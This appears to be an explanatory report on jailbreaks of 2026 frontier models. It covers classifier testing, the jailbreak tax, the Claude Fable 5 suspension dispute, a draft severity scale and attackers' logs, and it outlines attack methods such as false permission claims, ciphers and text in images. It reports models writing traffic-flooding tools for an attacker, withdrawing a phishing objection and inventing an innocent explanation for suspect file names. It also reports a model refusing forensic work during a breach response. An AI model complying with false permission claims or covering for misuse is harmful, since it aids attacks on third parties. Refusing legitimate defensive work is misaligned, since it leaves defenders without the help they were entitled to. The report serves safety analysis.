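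Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". Less serious jailbreaks may still exist. The company kept a wide safety margin around hacking, so the classifiers still block some harmless work, but they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong protections on Fable for biology and hacking. Organisations that need the model for work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

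SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model before its release on 17 November. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, asked the model for help evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers around the model switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all their safeguards on refused throughout.

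SecureBio's result is a good argument for having both kinds of protection, because the complete system still refused even though the model's own refusals had become weaker between two releases. Testers also need to examine each layer separately, since a test of the complete system alone would have missed the problem. The result doesn't measure how hard either layer is to jailbreak.

Companies usually describe a new model's safeguards by comparing them with its predecessor's, as FAR.AI complains. Such comparisons can show that a model has improved, but not whether Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-6.2 Astra.

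### Screening images and sound

A classifier that reads only typed text will miss a request written in a picture. Timm and colleagues therefore advise developers to run their filters on text extracted from images and other media. Output classifiers should be less affected, because the answer is usually text whatever form the request takes. An exchange classifier would still need the picture as input to assess an answer that depends on it.

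Probes may have an advantage here because the model turns images and sound into representations before it answers. But Zhang, Li and colleagues found that harmful requests with images often fail to trigger refusals learned from text. A probe trained mainly on text could have the same weakness, so developers would need to test it on images.

The tests so far are encouraging but limited. Some participants in the bounty program for Anthropic's prototype tried putting text in images, and none found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, whose toolkit could also turn requests into typographic images, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both studies combined these attempts with many others, so their overall results don't show how well the safeguards handle images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on vision separate from its tests of fixed and multi-turn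 jailbreaks. The protection against sound is even less certain, because neither Anthropic's bounty program nor FAR.AI's tests singled it out.

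## How serious a jailbreak is: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a single narrow jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic to withdraw it from all its customers. A month later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe the narrow jailbreak was, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. Severity depends on how valuable the unlocked help is, how many tasks the method works on, who could use it, and whether the same help is available elsewhere.

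### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues had found that the methods best at overcoming refusal often produced poor answers, but they had used a language model to grade the replies to harmful requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used questions with known answers, including 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They used a system prompt or further training to make Llama models refuse questions on these subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded the mathematics problems so that it would refuse them, for example by replacing apples with bombs.

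They define the jailbreak tax as

T = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone makes it refuse them, and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbreak obtains. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. When a second language model rewrote the requests to get past the refusals, the tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the answers were right. The rewriting may also have changed some of the problems, which would make the answers wrong even if the model was as competent as before.

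How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relation to how much it lowered the model's accuracy. Two rewriting attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions to Llama 3.1 70B, yet the answers it did get were nearly as accurate as usual. Someone who can't check the answers might prefer an attack that often fails but gets accurate answers, because they can see a refusal and try again but may not notice a wrong answer.

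Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic paper from May 2026, found that more capable Claude models lost less. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, the loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at maximum length. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of the 28 used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Greater ability helps less when an attack has changed the question itself.

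A jailbreak that leaves the question intact barely reduces a model's accuracy. Telling the Llama models to ignore the ban in their system prompt did not reduce their accuracy. AISI's automated attack on classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%, and it got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three Claude models. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers didn't make the answers worse.

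Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. Across the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on questions that need a lot of reasoning and 12.0% on questions that mostly need recall. In a preliminary test with a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, the loss was 40%. The Anthropic researchers nevertheless advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

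Even a jailbreak with no tax can be harmless. The tax only compares the jailbroken model's answers with those the same model would otherwise have given, and the attacker gains nothing if a weaker model would have given the same answers without a jailbreak.

### A disputed claim at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted model for a small group of trusted partners. Soon after, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives.

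According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also argued that getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse is not a true jailbreak of Fable, because separate classifiers guard against the most dangerous requests.

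Most researchers use the word more broadly. If Anthropic had trained Fable to withhold an answer and the hacker obtained it, the attack worked, even if the answer was useless. Anthropic's better argument is that the attack wasn't serious. The evidence for that comes from the company's own review of the screenshots and recent usage, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

### The suspension

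The claim that led to the suspension came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

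The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

Accounts of the hours before the order differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes spending hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Amodei refused the administration's request and that it then imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026).

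### The case for each side

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

Later tests supported this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement didn't mention. Every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

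Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers found the flaws by asking questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. More than 100 security experts called on the government to reverse its decision, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026).

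The government's argument depended on what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous at hacking for general release, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from using that ability. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, a bypass is more serious on Fable than on a weaker model, even if the first thing it yields is trivial. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

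IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof" of a security risk. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, reports that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified the findings. That would confirm that the method worked, but not how much it would help an attacker.

Fable's classifiers have a safety margin that blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a method can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Searching for flaws that other models can also find falls largely within this margin. Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it only unlocks requests within the margin. It treats jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour as more serious, and universal jailbreaks as the most serious.

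The published evidence favours Anthropic's view that Amazon's method was minor. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and the government's letter gave no details suggesting that Amazon had come closer to one. This evidence doesn't prove that the method could never have found harder flaws.

The suspension is also weak evidence of how seriously officials took this one jailbreak, because they had other worries about Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

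### How Fable came back

During the talks that followed, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts say all current models can be jailbroken in some way and there is no known technical fix. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance, and expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

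The government lifted the controls without getting such a guarantee. It approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and removed the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives 1 July as the start of Fable's return.

By then, Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique but also causes more false alarms during routine coding. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these as its own commitments, not as legal conditions for Fable's return. Some of them continue earlier work.

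Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which Amazon had got around, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

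| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | The method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
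| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below:

- CJS-0 is informational. A jailbreak with no capability gain goes here automatically, however broad or easy to use it is.
- CJS-1 is low and CJS-2 is medium. Anthropic describes narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, so most of them would probably belong here.
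- CJS-3 is high. A universal jailbreak is more likely to reach this level because it scores well for breadth, but it must also give attackers something new.
- CJS-4 is critical. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already in use to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix would take a long time.

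The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this rule, Amazon's technique would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

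### Weaknesses of the scale

Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, and the heavy reliance on capability gain is open to several objections. One is that testers can only score what a jailbreak has produced so far. A jailbreak tried only on easy flaws may score zero even though it would also work on hard ones. Reviewers could raise its level, but only if they suspected the problem.

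The comparison with other models also lets developers use each other's weaknesses to excuse their own. If three companies' models can all be tricked into helping with the same crime, each company could score its own jailbreak at zero because the other two models offer the same help. None would then have much reason to fix the problem.

Adding the scores together can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first is a tool for experts that few people could find or use, while the second is a minor problem that spreads more widely. Reviewers can correct for this too, but the more often they have to, the less the scale helps settle disputes like the one in June.

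A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain only if the help it produces is useful to experts. Help that benefits only novices scores lower, even if far more people could use it.

### Evidence from attackers' logs

Records of actual misuse give some idea of who uses jailbreaks and what they gain. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files left behind by attackers using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers ranged from novices to experts and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

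Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment they were targeting, and others described the work as a hacking competition or a search for flaws that a company would pay to hear about. Talos found no sophisticated encodings or tricks.

The analysis doesn't measure how often such claims succeeded, so "most of the time" is not a success rate. The logs also come from people who exposed them by accident, and more careful attackers may use different methods. Still, the logs show that attackers often don't need the elaborate techniques that researchers study.

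One of the attackers, who seemed to know little about programming, said they were testing their home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model wrote the tools to produce them. It later objected repeatedly, but by then the attacker had working software and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

Another operator wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of old addresses under a misleading subject line. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but withdrew its objection when the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other sources.

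Attackers' gains depended largely on their existing skill. Novices got programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into computers or finding unknown flaws. This supports Anthropic's decision to give the highest scores to jailbreaks that help experts. But the person with the Android TVs could still have done damage, and simply claiming to have permission is about as easy to discover and use as a jailbreak can be.

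Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* describes a more damaging case, in which attackers took about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data from Mexican government-related bodies. The attackers' logs contain attempts to jailbreak Claude, which they used at several stages of the campaign. The amount of data measures the damage done by the whole campaign, not how much the jailbreaks contributed to it.

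Stricter safeguards can also hurt the people under attack. When, in July 2026, intruders breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the incident. According to Cisco Talos, this delayed the company's response. When a model refused a request from one of the attackers in the Talos logs, the attacker simply switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.
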